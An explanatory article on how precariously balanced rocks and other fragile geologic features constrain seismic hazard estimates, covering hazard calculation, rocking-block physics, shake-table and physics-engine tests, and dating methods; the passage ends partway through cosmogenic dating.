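# Precariously balanced rocks and other fragile geologic features as evidence against high seismic hazard estimates

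## What can an unbroken rock say about earthquakes that nobody recorded?

A precariously balanced rock is a boulder that sits loose on a pedestal and would topple in moderate to strong earthquake shaking. It is the best-known kind of fragile geologic feature, a term for any natural structure that strong shaking would break or topple, such as a rock arch or a thin-walled cavity. If such a feature has stood for thousands of years, shaking strong enough to destroy it has probably not occurred there in that time. Since the early 1990s, seismologists have used this inference to check earthquake hazard calculations, which cover far longer periods than any written or instrumental record.

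Near Palmdale, California, dozens of balanced boulders stand 18 km from the San Andreas fault. On 9 January 1857, the Fort Tejon earthquake, of about magnitude 8, ruptured some 400 km of the fault, including the stretch beside these boulders. *Gauging Earthquake Hazards with Precariously Balanced Rocks* (2007), an *American Scientist* article by the seismologists James Brune, Matthew Purvance and Rasool Anooshehpoor, compares the boulders with US Geological Survey models, which imply that the earthquake shook the ground there hard enough to knock a person over. The boulders were almost certainly just as precarious in 1857, because granite in the desert keeps its shape for millennia. So either the shaking was weaker than the models imply, or the boulders are harder to topple than they look.

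### How seismologists calculate hazard

The standard calculation is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which the engineer C. Allin Cornell proposed in 1968. It estimates how often shaking at a given site will exceed each level, and doesn't require predicting when individual earthquakes will happen. Researchers had tried to make such predictions from well levels, magnetic fields and animal behaviour, without real success.

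An analyst starts with every fault that could shake the site, up to perhaps 500 km away. Measurements on either side of a fault give its slip rate, the speed at which the two sides move relative to each other. If the fault is locked between earthquakes, as most are, it slips only during them, so a slip rate of 30 mm a year means 15 m of slip every 500 years. That slip could come in a few large earthquakes or many small ones. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found a regular relation between the magnitude and frequency of earthquakes, which analysts use to turn the slip rate into an annual rate of earthquakes at each magnitude.

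A hazard estimate also needs a ground-motion model, a formula that gives the distribution of shaking at a site for an earthquake of given size and distance. Researchers fit these formulas to recordings from around the world and adjust for ground type, since soft sediment, such as the fill of the Los Angeles basin, usually shakes harder than bedrock. Two common measures of shaking are peak ground acceleration, the ground's largest acceleration, in units of gravity (g), and peak ground velocity, its largest speed, in centimetres or metres per second. Both matter for balanced rocks, because a long push can topple a boulder that a sharper but briefer jolt would leave standing.

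The analyst then adds up the contributions of all the earthquakes thought possible:

ν(z) = Σ λᵢ × P(Z > z | mᵢ, rᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the annual rate of earthquake i, mᵢ its magnitude and rᵢ its distance, and P is the probability, from the ground-motion model, that the shaking Z exceeds the level z. If a fault produces a large earthquake once in 200 years on average, and each has a 1-in-50 chance of causing shaking above some level, that fault adds 1/200 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000 per year, to the rate for that level. Repeating the sum for every level gives the hazard curve, the annual rate at which shaking exceeds each level.

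The mean return period is one divided by that rate. *San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis* (Rood, Stafford and Rood, 2024), for example, gives its main result for a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, or a return period of 10,000 years. The return period is an average, so the shaking need not occur at regular intervals. Building codes in California refer to shaking with a return period of about 2,500 years, which has roughly a 2% chance of occurring in any 50 years.

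Hazard calculations treat two kinds of uncertainty separately. Earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance produce different shaking, and the ground-motion model includes this natural, or "aleatory", variability in each hazard curve. Analysts are also unsure which ground-motion model is right, how fast a fault slips, and whether they have found all the faults. The hazard assessments for Los Angeles in use in 2007, for example, left out the Puente Hills fault, which lies buried beneath the city. Analysts represent this "epistemic" uncertainty with a logic tree, a set of alternative models and inputs, each weighted by how strongly experts believe in it. Each path through the tree gives a hazard curve, and analysts report the weighted mean along with a range. A surviving boulder can be evidence against particular branches of the tree, including those that assume too much aleatory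 variability.

### A century of records

Instruments have recorded strong shaking for about a hundred years, and written accounts of earthquakes in the American West begin in the 1800s. Engineers need to estimate shaking over much longer periods. *Use of Fragile Geologic Structures as Indicators of Unexceeded Ground Motions* (Baker, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) gives the relevant rates as 1 in a million per year for nuclear power plants and 1 in a billion per year for nuclear waste repositories. At any one site, a century of recording has about a 1% chance of including shaking that occurs on average once in 10,000 years.

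Geologists can extend the record of earthquakes by digging trenches across faults and dating the layers that past ruptures have offset. According to the magazine High Country News, such work has identified ten earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more on the southern San Andreas in the last thousand years. Trenching gives the dates and rough sizes of earthquakes, but it doesn't show how hard the ground shook at a site some distance away. Lisa Grant Ludwig, who studied prehistoric San Andreas earthquakes for 20 years, told the magazine that shaking varies a great deal from place to place as the waves cross different rocks and soils. In Nevada and Utah, where a major fault may rupture only once in a thousand years, the written record is even sparser.

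Ground-motion models pool earthquakes from many regions, using shaking recorded in Taiwan or Turkey to estimate shaking that California has yet to experience. These estimates are least reliable where the hazard is greatest, because few instruments have recorded a very large earthquake from close by.

### Why rarer shaking comes out stronger

For earthquakes of a given size and distance, recorded shaking fits a lognormal distribution well, meaning that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve. A bell curve never reaches zero, so the model gives every level of shaking, however extreme, some probability.

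The effect is easiest to see with a single fault. Suppose it produces the same large earthquake every 200 years on average, the median peak acceleration at a nearby site is 0.3 g, and the natural logarithm of the acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.6. Each standard deviation above the median multiplies the acceleration by about 1.8.

| Standard deviations above the median | Peak ground acceleration | Chance of exceeding it in one earthquake | Mean return period |
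|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 g | 1 in 2 | 400 years |
| 1 | 0.55 g | 1 in 6 | 1,300 years |
| 2 | 1.0 g | 1 in 44 | 8,800 years |
| 3 | 1.8 g | 1 in 740 | 150,000 years |
| 4 | 3.3 g | 1 in 32,000 | 6.3 million years |
| 5 | 6.0 g | 1 in 3.5 million | 700 million years |

The fault and its earthquake are the same in every row. The acceleration grows only because the analyst is asking about rarer outcomes, and the mathematics sets no upper limit on it. A 1998 analysis of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository, produced a value of 11 g in this way for a rate of 1 in 100 million per year. Baker and colleagues note that no earthquake recording has matched the upper end of those estimates, and that many seismologists doubt such motions are physically possible.

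Glenn Biasi, a seismologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, told High Country News that the width of the tail is "the most expensive thing in earthquake engineering". Strengthening a bridge to withstand 0.5 g when 0.3 g would have been enough can cost as much as building a new one.

Baker and colleagues reject cutting the distribution off at, say, three standard deviations, because no observation supports any particular cut-off and the cut would be relative to a model's median, with no physical process behind it. Physical limits are more promising, since rock has a finite shear strength and cannot transmit motion that would break it. The weak rock near the surface probably sets the tightest limit. Limits at the earthquake source are much harder to establish, because nobody can sample the rock there. Fragile features offer a different sort of constraint, evidence of what has and has not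 happened at the site itself.

### How fragile features form

Most balanced rocks in the Mojave Desert are granite, and they took shape underground. Molten rock cooled miles below the surface around 100 million years ago, and tectonic movement later cracked it. Groundwater seeped along the cracks and rotted the rock on either side, leaving rounded cores surrounded by crumbling rock. As erosion lowered the land surface, it carried off the crumbling rock and left the cores stacked with nothing joining them. Occasionally one has the size, shape and position to be precarious.

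The boulders at Yucca Mountain formed differently, as Brune and Whitney explain in *Precarious Rocks and Seismic Shaking at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*. They consist of welded tuff, a hard rock made of fused volcanic ash, which breaks along its joints into large angular blocks. Roots and ice wedge a block away from the cliff, fine debris from upslope fills the crack, and erosion eventually washes the debris out, leaving the block isolated. In softer tuff nearby, the surface hardened while weathering wore away the interior, and a delicate arch remained.

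Brune and Whitney also considered whether weak earthquakes might shift boulders into precarious positions. They thought this was probably uncommon, because shaking strong enough to move a boulder is almost strong enough to topple it. They found one possible example, a free-standing column of loose sediment that a magnitude 3.8 earthquake had apparently split from a trench wall in 1993. The column collapsed within three months.

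Glaciers left the balanced boulders of the north-eastern United States. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Balancing Act* describes geologist William Menke's fieldwork on boulders in Harriman State Park, north of Manhattan, that melting ice set down more than 10,000 years ago. Lithophysae, which are cavities left by bubbles of volcanic gas in cooling tuff, are far older. Those at Yucca Mountain date from 12.8 million years ago and range from about a centimetre to nearly two metres across. Baker and colleagues also list natural bridges, steep cliffs and deposits that strong shaking would liquefy as fragile features.

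How far back a feature's evidence reaches depends largely on how the feature formed. Sandstone spires form and disappear too quickly to be of much use. Hoodoos, pillars of soft material that can hold up a rock, also form fairly quickly, so Brune and Whitney infer from those in Death Valley only that no strong shaking has occurred there for at least the last few hundred years. Even a fairly short span can help where written history contains no great earthquake, as in the Pacific Northwest. *Survey of fragile geologic features and their quasi-static earthquake ground-motion constraints* (2022) covers 58 candidate features in southern Oregon.

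### From a curiosity to a method

In 1890 the Harvard geologist Nathaniel Southgate Shaler suggested in a popular book, *Aspects of the Earth*, that balanced boulders showed no strong earthquake had struck nearby in recent times. Such remarks lacked a time scale, as the American Scientist article explains, so "recent" could mean a century or ten thousand years.

Brune found the time scale almost by accident. While looking for places to put seismometers near Yucca Mountain, he noticed a number of precarious rocks. At a geologists' meeting afterwards, he heard Charles Harrington and John Whitney speak about erosion there. They had been studying desert varnish, a dark coating of clay and of manganese and iron oxides that builds up on rock in dry places, and they explained that varnished rock has been exposed for thousands of years. Brune remembered that his rocks were dark with it. He and Whitney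 published the idea in a short 1992 paper, asking in its title whether such rocks were "paleoindicators of maximum ground acceleration". *Dating previously balanced rocks in seismically active parts of California and Nevada* (1998) reported ages of more than 10,500 years for all the boulders dated.

*Precariously balanced rocks and ground-motion maps for Southern California* (Brune, 1996) compared groups of balanced rocks to seismoscopes, simple instruments that register whether shaking has occurred but not how it changed over time. Brune had documented more than 50 balanced rocks near Victorville, 30 km from the San Andreas fault.

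If the comparison is sound, balanced rocks should be missing where the ground is known to have shaken violently. Brune and Whitney searched near the sites of large earthquakes from Fort Tejon in 1857 to Landers, California, in 1992. They found no zones of balanced rocks within 20 km of the places where the most energy was released, although suitable granite and tuff were plentiful. Many slopes also had boulders heaped at the bottom. This is good evidence that strong shaking clears such rocks away.

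A 20 km boundary is also hard to reconcile with Palmdale, at 18 km, and with Lovejoy Buttes, where Rood and colleagues studied five balanced rocks 15 km from the San Andreas (Cano Bordajandi, *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*, 2024). The earlier searches were quick reconnaissance, and they measured distance from the zones of greatest energy release, which need not be the nearest point on the fault. That may explain some of the conflict, but 20 km still does not look like a dependable boundary.

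Hazard modellers were slow to adopt the method. In October 2010, a workshop in Reno set out to advise the USGS on using fragile features in its national maps (Anderson, Brune and colleagues, 2011, *Workshop Report*). A decade later, *Evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features* (2021) still described such use as scarce.

### Why the evidence runs one way

Most geological evidence of past earthquakes consists of damage. In announcing a session for its 2025 meeting, the Seismological Society of America listed landslides, liquefied sediments and underwater mudflows among the traces of past shaking, but described fragile features as "negative evidence for maximum shaking intensities". An intact feature is evidence only of what did not happen, which limits what anyone can conclude from it.

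Suppose a boulder has been equally fragile for 10,000 years. If shaking strong enough to topple it came once in 2,000 years on average, its chance of surviving would be less than 1%, so finding it upright is strong evidence against any hazard curve with that rate. Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 20,000 per year and an analyst has estimated 1 in a million, which is fifty times too low. The boulder would still have about a 60% chance of standing today, and its survival would give the analyst no reason to raise the estimate. Survival becomes more likely as the hazard falls, so it can be evidence against a high estimate but never against a low one. Baker and colleagues therefore call their test a "one-way comparison", because they use it only to check for contradiction, not for a match.

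The absence of balanced rocks does not show that a hazard estimate is too low. Some rocks never weather into precarious shapes, and most of the formations on Bare Mountain, near Yucca Mountain, do not seem to produce them. Erosion and people can also topple boulders without an earthquake. To show that an estimate is too low, geologists need positive evidence of earthquakes, such as landslides or offset layers.

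A standing boulder also doesn't show how often weaker shaking occurred. One that would topple at 0.3 g may have stood through 0.1 g a hundred times. It is direct evidence only about its own site, although Anderson, Biasi and Brune (2014) argue in *Precarious rocks* that many such sites together can constrain the general variability of ground motion, which sets the width of the lognormal tail.

Five glacial boulders in New York and Vermont are generally consistent with the average shaking in the USGS's 2023 national model, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Precariously Balanced Rocks in New York, Vermont Provide Limits on Earthquake Shaking* (2024). They would be just as consistent with a model that put the hazard at a tenth of that level, because a rock that is still standing limits only how strong past shaking could have been, not how weak.

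## How hard must the ground shake to topple a balanced rock?

Researchers can use a standing rock to put an upper limit on past shaking only if they know what shaking would have toppled it. Pushing it over would destroy the evidence, so they estimate its fragility from its shape, using a theory of rocking blocks that grew out of Victorian earthquake studies. They check the theory with shake tables and computer simulations.

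### When a block starts to rock

The simplest model is a rigid rectangular block on a level base, with enough friction to stop it sliding. If the block tips, it pivots on one of its bottom edges, called the rocking point. The model uses two measurements of the block, the distance R from the rocking point to the centre of mass and the angle α between that line and the vertical. Tall, thin blocks have a small α. An irregular boulder has a rocking point on each side, and R and α can differ between them.

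When the ground accelerates sideways at a rate a, the block's inertia makes it lag behind, as if a force m × a were pushing its centre of mass the other way. This push tips the block about the rocking point with a torque of m a R cos α, while the block's weight holds it down with a torque of m g R sin α. Rocking begins when the push wins:

m a R cos α > m g R sin α, or a > g tan α

Mass and size both cancel, so a pebble and a house-sized boulder of the same shape begin to rock at the same acceleration.

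Once the block has tilted by an angle θ, the horizontal force needed to hold it there falls to m g tan(α − θ), reaching zero when θ equals α. A steady acceleration just above g tan α would therefore topple the block, so seismologists call g tan α the quasi-static toppling acceleration. In an earthquake, though, the ground usually reverses direction within a fraction of a second, and a block that has barely begun to tilt drops back.

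### Why toppling takes more

To topple, the block has to tilt until its centre of mass is directly above the rocking point. This raises the centre of mass from a height of R cos α to R, which takes an energy of m g R (1 − cos α). *Rocking of rigid blocks* (Charalampakis, Tsiatas and Tsopelas, 2021) uses this energy balance to determine whether a moving block will topple. A slender block tilting outwards will topple if its angular speed is greater than p(α − θ), where p = √(3g/4R). This threshold is approximate, but practically exact for α below 40°. Larger blocks have a smaller p, so they rock more slowly.

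Suppose that the ground accelerates steadily at a rate a for a time t, and then keeps moving at constant speed. Solving the equation of motion for a slender block, and applying the energy rule at the end of the push, gives the shortest push that will topple it:

t = (1/p) × ln[a / (a − g tan α)]

For a block 2 m tall and 0.6 m wide, tan α is half the width divided by half the height, or 0.3, so α is about 17° and the block begins to rock at 0.3 g. R is 1.04 m, which makes p about 2.7 per second. The table gives the shortest push that topples this block, and the same for two others of the same shape, one a quarter of its size and one four times its size.

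| Ground acceleration | 0.5 m block | 2 m block | 8 m block | Ground speed after the push that topples the 2 m block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 g | 0.45 s | 0.90 s | 1.8 s | 2.9 m/s |
| 0.45 g | 0.21 s | 0.41 s | 0.83 s | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.6 g | 0.13 s | 0.26 s | 0.52 s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.9 g | 0.08 s | 0.15 s | 0.31 s | 1.3 m/s |

All three blocks begin to rock at 0.3 g, but a block four times as large must be pushed for twice as long before it topples. A jolt of 0.9 g lasting a tenth of a second would topple the smallest block and leave the other two standing.

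To topple the 2 m block, a single push must also leave the ground moving at about 1.1 m/s or more, however strong the push is. In general, this minimum speed is tan α × √(4gR/3), so it grows with the square root of the block's size.

Real shaking differs from a single push because the ground has to stop again, and as it slows it pushes the block back towards upright, or even over the other side. Several weaker pushes can also topple a block if they keep arriving while it is rocking. Even so, the example shows why g tan α is a poor estimate of the strongest shaking a rock could have survived. Assuming that the 2 m block had never experienced more than 0.3 g would exaggerate the evidence against a high hazard estimate.

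### From Mallet to Housner

The Irish physicist Robert Mallet used fallen objects to investigate the Neapolitan earthquake of 1857. He reported in his 1862 treatise that slender objects, such as stone monuments and brick columns, fell more easily than squat ones. According to the American Scientist article, John Milne and Fusakichi Omori later stood columns on carts in Japan and shook the carts to measure how easily the columns fell.

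According to a Victorian text on the Essex Field Club's website, Milne found that a single earthquake could throw columns in various directions, so they were practically useless for telling which way the ground had moved. The text also criticises attempts to calculate the ground's speed from overthrown objects, because they were based on the assumption that an earthquake was one sudden jerk.

In 1927 the physicist Paul Kirkpatrick showed, by theory and experiment, that the formula Mallet had used gives only the acceleration at which a block starts to rock. Researchers also still assumed that a block loses no energy when it swings back through upright and lands on its other edge, which would violate the conservation of momentum. H. Kimura and K. Iida corrected this error in 1934, but they published in Japanese and Western researchers overlooked their work.

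If a rectangular block neither bounces nor slides, each impact multiplies its angular speed by 1 − (3/2) sin²α. The 2 m block in the example would lose about 12% of its angular speed, and 23% of its kinetic energy, each time it rocked from one edge to the other. A more slender block would lose less.

George Housner, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, derived the same result independently in the early 1960s. During the Chilean earthquakes of May 1960, several tall, slender structures survived while others that looked more stable suffered severe damage. In an analysis published in 1963, Housner attributed this to size, since a large structure is harder to overturn than a small one of the same proportions.

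Housner wrongly assumed that, under a push that rises and falls smoothly, a block topples only if it has reached the balance point by the time the push ends. As Charalampakis and colleagues explain, a block still short of that point can be moving fast enough to pass it. Baoping Shi and colleagues, including Brune and Anooshehpoor, later published the correct energy condition for a block that topples without first rocking back.

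### Why stronger shaking can leave a block standing

Nobody can solve the equations of rocking exactly for a realistic earthquake, so in 1980 the engineer Solomon Yim and two co-workers simulated the rocking on a computer. They found that a block that toppled in one record of shaking sometimes survived the same record at a higher amplitude.

This happens because a stronger first pulse tilts the block further, so the block takes longer to swing back. The next pulse, which might have added to the swing in the weaker version of the record, can then arrive at a different point in the swing and oppose it.

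Shake-table tests show the same behaviour. Anooshehpoor, Purvance and colleagues (2006), in *Precarious Rock Methodology for Seismic Hazard*, shook objects with ten different motions at the University of Nevada, Reno. They started each motion at a peak acceleration of 0.1 g and raised the peak in steps of 0.025 g. An object that toppled in one run might stay up in the next, stronger one, so they removed it only after it had toppled three times in a row.

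A single toppling threshold is therefore not enough to describe a rock. But when Yim's team ran many different motions, stronger shaking toppled a block more often. Researchers can describe this relationship with a fragility function, which gives the probability that a feature fails at each level of shaking. They can then combine it with a hazard curve to calculate how likely the rock was to survive.

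### Why a long push matters more than a sharp jolt

Yim had little computing power. Matthew Purvance later ran dozens of simulated blocks through more than 1,000 synthetic records of shaking, which took a network of computers months. He found that he could estimate the probability of toppling from the block's size and shape, the peak ground acceleration, and the ratio of peak ground velocity to peak ground acceleration (PGV/PGA).

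PGV/PGA has units of time and roughly measures how long the main push lasts. In sinusoidal motion, it equals the period divided by 2π. With a peak acceleration of 0.5 g and a period of 0.2 seconds, the ground reaches only 0.16 m/s, far below the 1.1 m/s needed for a single push to topple the 2 m block. With the same peak acceleration and a period of 2 seconds, it reaches 1.6 m/s, which could well topple the block.

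The 1999 magnitude 7.6 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan produced both kinds of shaking because the ratio increased as the rupture travelled north. According to the American Scientist article, the southern motion, reproduced on a shake table, would feel like standing on a washing machine, while the northern motion would feel more like a bully's shove in the chest and might knock a person down.

Purvance, Anooshehpoor and Brune (2008) published the resulting formula in *Freestanding block overturning fragilities*. It covers blocks that are 0.54 to 3.6 m tall and 2.1 to 6.6 times as tall as they are wide. It also works with measures other than peak velocity, such as the response of a simple oscillator with a period of one or two seconds. All these measures reflect the length of the main acceleration pulse.

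In the Reno tests, the team checked these predictions against more than two dozen objects, 20 to 120 cm tall. The objects included blocks of wood, aluminium and granite, steel I-beams with added weights, and three granite boulders. The test motions came from earthquakes in California, Mexico, Turkey, Taiwan and Alaska, and from synthetic records. Grip tape or rough concrete kept the objects from sliding.

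The team raised the shaking in small steps, so an object had many chances to fall before the shaking reached a level at which toppling was likely. In simulations, the first fall most often came at a level where the probability of toppling was about 16%, so the team compared the test results with the level at which the formula predicts a 16% chance.

The I-beams, which have sharp, simple edges, matched the predictions closely, and the small blocks matched them less closely. Wooden and aluminium blocks of the same dimensions toppled at nearly the same levels of shaking, as expected if toppling depends on geometry rather than mass. The boulders toppled at consistently lower accelerations than the formula predicted.

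### How uneven bases make real rocks weaker

The boulders fell early because of bumps on their undersides. An ideal block pivots on its outer edge, but a boulder can begin to tip on a bump closer to the line directly below its centre of mass, which gives it a smaller effective α. As the tilt grows, the boulder shifts from one bump to the next until it reaches the outermost one.

Photographs and scans can't always show where these points are, because the base of the rock hides them. Anooshehpoor helped develop a way to find them without toppling the rock. A winch pulls the rock sideways while a load cell measures the force and an inclinometer measures the tilt. For an ideal block, the force would start at m g tan α and fall smoothly as the block tilted, but for a real rock it changes irregularly as the rock moves from bump to bump.

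The team keeps pulling until the force begins to fall in a nearly straight line, which means that the rock is now turning on its outermost point. They then lower it back into place. The straight part of the curve gives the rock's mass and the α of that outermost point, and the highest force gives its effective angle:

effective α = arctan(highest force / weight)

The three boulders in the shake-table tests had effective angles 20% to 30% smaller than if their edges had been perfectly sharp. With this correction, the formula predicted their behaviour quite well. If the 2 m block had a similarly rough base, it would begin to rock at between 0.21 and 0.24 g instead of 0.3 g. Three boulders are too few to establish a standard correction for all rocks, but researchers don't need one if they can pull the rock they are studying.

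Pulling on the rocks is hard work, however, because most of them stand far from any road. The team has had to improvise with straps, chains, hydraulic pistons, blocks of wood and circus-tent anchors. Anooshehpoor and colleagues field-tested four rocks near Yucca Mountain.

Measuring a rock's shape is much easier than it used to be. Photogrammetry builds a three-dimensional model from overlapping photographs, and laser scanning measures the surface directly. Researchers use the model to calculate the rock's volume and, assuming its density is uniform, its centre of mass. *3-D Reconstructions and Numerical Simulations of Precarious Rocks in Southern California* combines ground-based laser scans with drone images to model balanced rocks near the Elsinore fault, east of San Diego.

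In *Integrated Mapping and Physics-Engine-Based Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Chen, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2026) apply such methods to whole groups of rocks in Arizona and California's southern Sierra Nevada. Their software picks out freestanding rocks in drone and lidar data and separates each from its pedestal, using a few points marked by hand where the two meet. It then estimates the smallest contact angle and the acceleration needed to overturn the rock. This makes large surveys practical, although a pulling test can detect a hidden bump that a scan from outside can't.

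### Where the flat model fails

Rocking-block theory treats a rock as a flat cross-section that tips left or right. Real rocks can also twist and roll. If someone tips a cup slightly and lets go, for example, it rolls around its rim and comes up on a slightly different side instead of rocking straight back and forth.

Li and Shi (2008), in *Response of 3D Free Axisymmetrical Rigid Objects under Seismic Excitations*, simulated a cylinder in two and three dimensions. The two models gave nearly the same toppling acceleration for simple pulses at most frequencies, but clearly different results for a record of the 1940 Imperial Valley earthquake in California. Vertical shaking also mattered more in three dimensions than earlier two-dimensional models had suggested. A cylinder is a special case because it rolls easily, but these results are a good reason to simulate important rocks in three dimensions.

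The standard tool for this is the discrete element method, which represents the rock and pedestal as rigid bodies that can overlap slightly where they touch. The program calculates the contact forces from the amount of overlap, then advances the rock's motion by one time step. The steps have to be very short to keep the calculation stable, and the program must update every point of contact at each step, so a detailed boulder can take hours to simulate for a single earthquake.

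A physics engine, a kind of software that programmers use for games and robotics, is a faster alternative. It calculates the sudden change in motion that will stop two objects from passing through each other, instead of following the forces through each tiny compression. This shortcut is useful here only if it still predicts correctly when a rock will fall.

### Testing a physics engine on a real boulder

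Checking such software requires physical tests, which are awkward with boulders because someone has to put the rock back in exactly the same position after every fall, often with a crane or a forklift. In *Shakebot*, Chen, Keating and colleagues (2022) built a tabletop robotic shake table for small, 3D-printed copies of balanced rocks. The table costs about $1,300 without its camera and can move a 2 kg object at up to 1.2 g and 0.5 m/s. It can produce a single pulse with a chosen peak acceleration and PGV/PGA ratio, or replay a recorded earthquake. The design and software are free to copy.

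A plastic copy lacks a boulder's mass and doesn't rebound like stone. *Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Chen, Mahalle and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses data from tests on a natural rock, reported in *Uncertainty in overturning of precariously balanced rocks due to basal contact* (Saifullah and Wittich, 2023). The rock weighs 353.8 kg and stands about 0.8 m high on a footprint of roughly 0.3 by 0.6 m. A large shake table subjected it to 582 recorded earthquake motions, scaled to different strengths, all along one horizontal axis.

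The same data included a laser-scanned model of the rock's shape. Chen's team loaded this model into a program called Virtual Shake Robot 2, which uses the PyBullet physics engine. They then adjusted five settings that control the contact between rock and pedestal:

- lateral friction, which resists sliding
- spinning friction, which resists twisting
- restitution, or bounciness
- contact stiffness
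- contact damping, which removes energy

They tuned one setting at a time and ran all 582 motions for every value they tried. They scored each value by averaging three measures: the share of all outcomes the program got right, the share of predicted falls that were real, and the share of real falls it predicted. The score stopped improving after four or five rounds.

The tuned physics engine predicted the outcome correctly for 88% of the motions, compared with 87% for the discrete element method. Of the falls it predicted, 87% were real, compared with 85% for the discrete element method, and it predicted 85% of the real falls, compared with 84%. These differences are too small to show that the physics engine is more accurate, but it is clearly no worse on this rock. Its errors clustered near the boundary between falling and standing, where small differences in the motion matter most.

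For one record of the 1992 Landers earthquake, scaled to 0.6 g, the physics engine took 4.3 seconds and the discrete element method took 13 hours. Over 15 test motions, the physics engine was between 670 and 10,900 times as fast for the detailed boulder, and between 250 and 500 times as fast for a plain rectangular block. The paper describes the gain as 100 to 100,000 times, but the largest gain in its timings is only about a tenth of that upper figure. The physics engine is still fast enough for a desktop computer to run the hundreds of thousands of simulations needed to explore how uncertain a rock's fragility is.

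### Why more friction makes a rock easier to topple

Chen and colleagues used this speed to vary each setting in turn and measure how much it changed the level of shaking with a 95% chance of toppling the rock. Lateral friction had the strongest consistent effect. More friction made the rock easier to topple because it had to tilt back and forth instead of sliding when the ground jerked. Sliding a little uses up energy and weakens the push that would tip the rock.

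Bounciness and spinning friction mattered little, though the rock's position made twisting unlikely. Stiffness and damping shifted the toppling boundary, but raising them did not consistently make the rock more or less stable.

The friction result also affects the older estimates, because neither classical theory nor the Reno tests allow for sliding. If a natural rock can slide on its pedestal, those methods probably make it look more fragile than it is, and so exaggerate the case against a high hazard estimate. Ignoring bumps on the base has the opposite effect. Researchers can measure the effect of the bumps by pulling the rock, but they usually have to take its friction from laboratory values for similar stone. The 2026 study found the friction effect on only one rock, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may depend strongly on shape.

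The accuracy figures need some caution because the team tuned and tested the program on the same 582 motions. The discrete element settings came from the best fit to the same rock, so the comparison between the two programs is fair, but both would probably do worse on a new one. McPhillips (2026), in *Review of "Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks"*, accepted the limitation of testing a single rock because shake-table tests are so difficult. A second reviewer asked whether the simulated rock fell in the same direction as the real one, and the team replied that they had not compared this systematically.

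*Validating Physics-engine Simulations of Precariously Balanced Rocks for Hazards Applications* tests the approach on other objects by comparing the Virtual Shake Robot with 312 earlier shake-table runs on five concrete blocks. The program matched 75% of the outcomes. Most of the misses came at levels of shaking where published fragility functions gave an intermediate chance of toppling. At those levels, a slight change in the block's position or in the motion can decide the result, so no program is likely to predict every run. A hazard test depends more on whether the program topples the rock in the right proportion of runs at each level of shaking, which the 75% figure does not measure.

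## How long has a rock been as fragile as it is now?

A rock that is still standing is evidence that the ground has not shaken hard enough to topple it, but only for the time the rock has had its present shape and footing. Seismologists call this time the rock's fragility age. It is far shorter than the age of the stone, and often much shorter than the time the rock's surface has been exposed.

The granite of a Mojave boulder solidified about 100 million years ago, but that age is irrelevant to recent earthquakes. The boulder's top might have emerged from the ground 40,000 years ago, while soil still held the rest in place and kept any earthquake from toppling it. The boulder became precarious only when the ground surface fell below the contact between boulder and pedestal, perhaps 10,000 years ago. If a geologist dated a chip from the top and used that age in a hazard test, the test would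 include 30,000 years in which the boulder could not have fallen.

This problem largely doesn't arise with glacial boulders. *Studies of Fragile Geologic Features in Central New England, USA* covers large boulders in Massachusetts, New Hampshire and western Maine that became delicately balanced as the ice sheet melted, between 21,000 and 15,000 years ago. The time since the melting is therefore a reasonable estimate of their fragility age, whereas in deserts geologists usually have to date the rocks themselves.

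### What desert varnish can date

In *Precarious Rocks and Seismic Shaking at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, Brune and Whitney judged from the darkness of the desert varnish that many of the mountain's boulders had been in position for more than 10,000 years, and probably for several tens of thousands. Some of the darkest varnish on the slopes had given exposure ages of more than 100,000 years. But colour is only a rough guide to age, and they acknowledged that estimating when a particular rock reached its present position is difficult.

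The layers inside the varnish are more informative. Varnish grows only micrometres in a thousand years, and its chemistry depends on the climate. Wet periods leave dark layers rich in manganese, and dry periods leave paler ones. In varnish microlamination dating, geologists cut a slice thin enough to see through and match its layers, under a microscope, to a regional sequence that other researchers have calibrated on landforms of known age.

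Varnish dating gives a minimum age for a rock surface, because varnish may start to form long after the surface is exposed, and it can flake off and form again. In a hazard test, underestimating the age is the safer error because it understates the evidence against a high hazard estimate.

In *Dating precariously balanced rocks in seismically active parts of California and Nevada*, Bell, Brune and three colleagues estimated minimum ages from rock varnish and maximum ages from chlorine-36, an isotope that cosmic rays produce in rock. The boulders at Victorville and Jacumba in southern California had stood for at least 10,500 years. At Yucca Mountain, the minimum ages ranged from 10,500 to 27,000 years.

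Stirling, Ledgerwood and colleagues (2010), in *Age of unstable bedrock landforms southwest of Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, found varnish ages of 12,500 to 36,000 years for unstable outcrops of welded tuff at three sites in the Amargosa Desert. The youngest age came from a site 10 km from the Death Valley–Furnace Creek fault, which suggested to them that outcrops near major active faults may change more often.

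Even a correct varnish age applies only to the surface under the varnish. The top of a boulder may have been exposed before the boulder became fragile, so the minimum exposure age of a sample from there could exceed the boulder's fragility age. A varnish age is a safe minimum for the fragility age only if the sampled surface was exposed when the rock took on its present form or later, as with a face exposed when the last supporting block fell away.

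### How cosmic rays date a surface

Cosmogenic dating measures how long cosmic rays have been striking a rock. These high-energy particles from space collide with atoms in the atmosphere and set off showers of neutrons. Some neutrons reach the ground and hit oxygen atoms in quartz, occasionally breaking one apart and leaving an atom of beryllium-10. This isotope is radioactive, but its half-life is about 1.4 million years, so only about 1% decays in 20,000 years.

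At sea level, a gram of quartz on an open surface gains roughly four atoms of beryllium-10 a year. It gains more at high altitude, where there is less air overhead to stop the neutrons. Geologists chip a sample from the rock, separate and clean the quartz, dissolve it, and count the beryllium-10 atoms with an accelerator mass spectrometer. If decay and erosion are small, the age is:

t = (N − N₀) / (P × S)

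Here N is the measured concentration, and N₀ is the inheritance, the concentration already in the quartz when the surface emerged. P is the yearly production on an open, level surface at that site, and S is the fraction of cosmic rays that gets past the surrounding rock.

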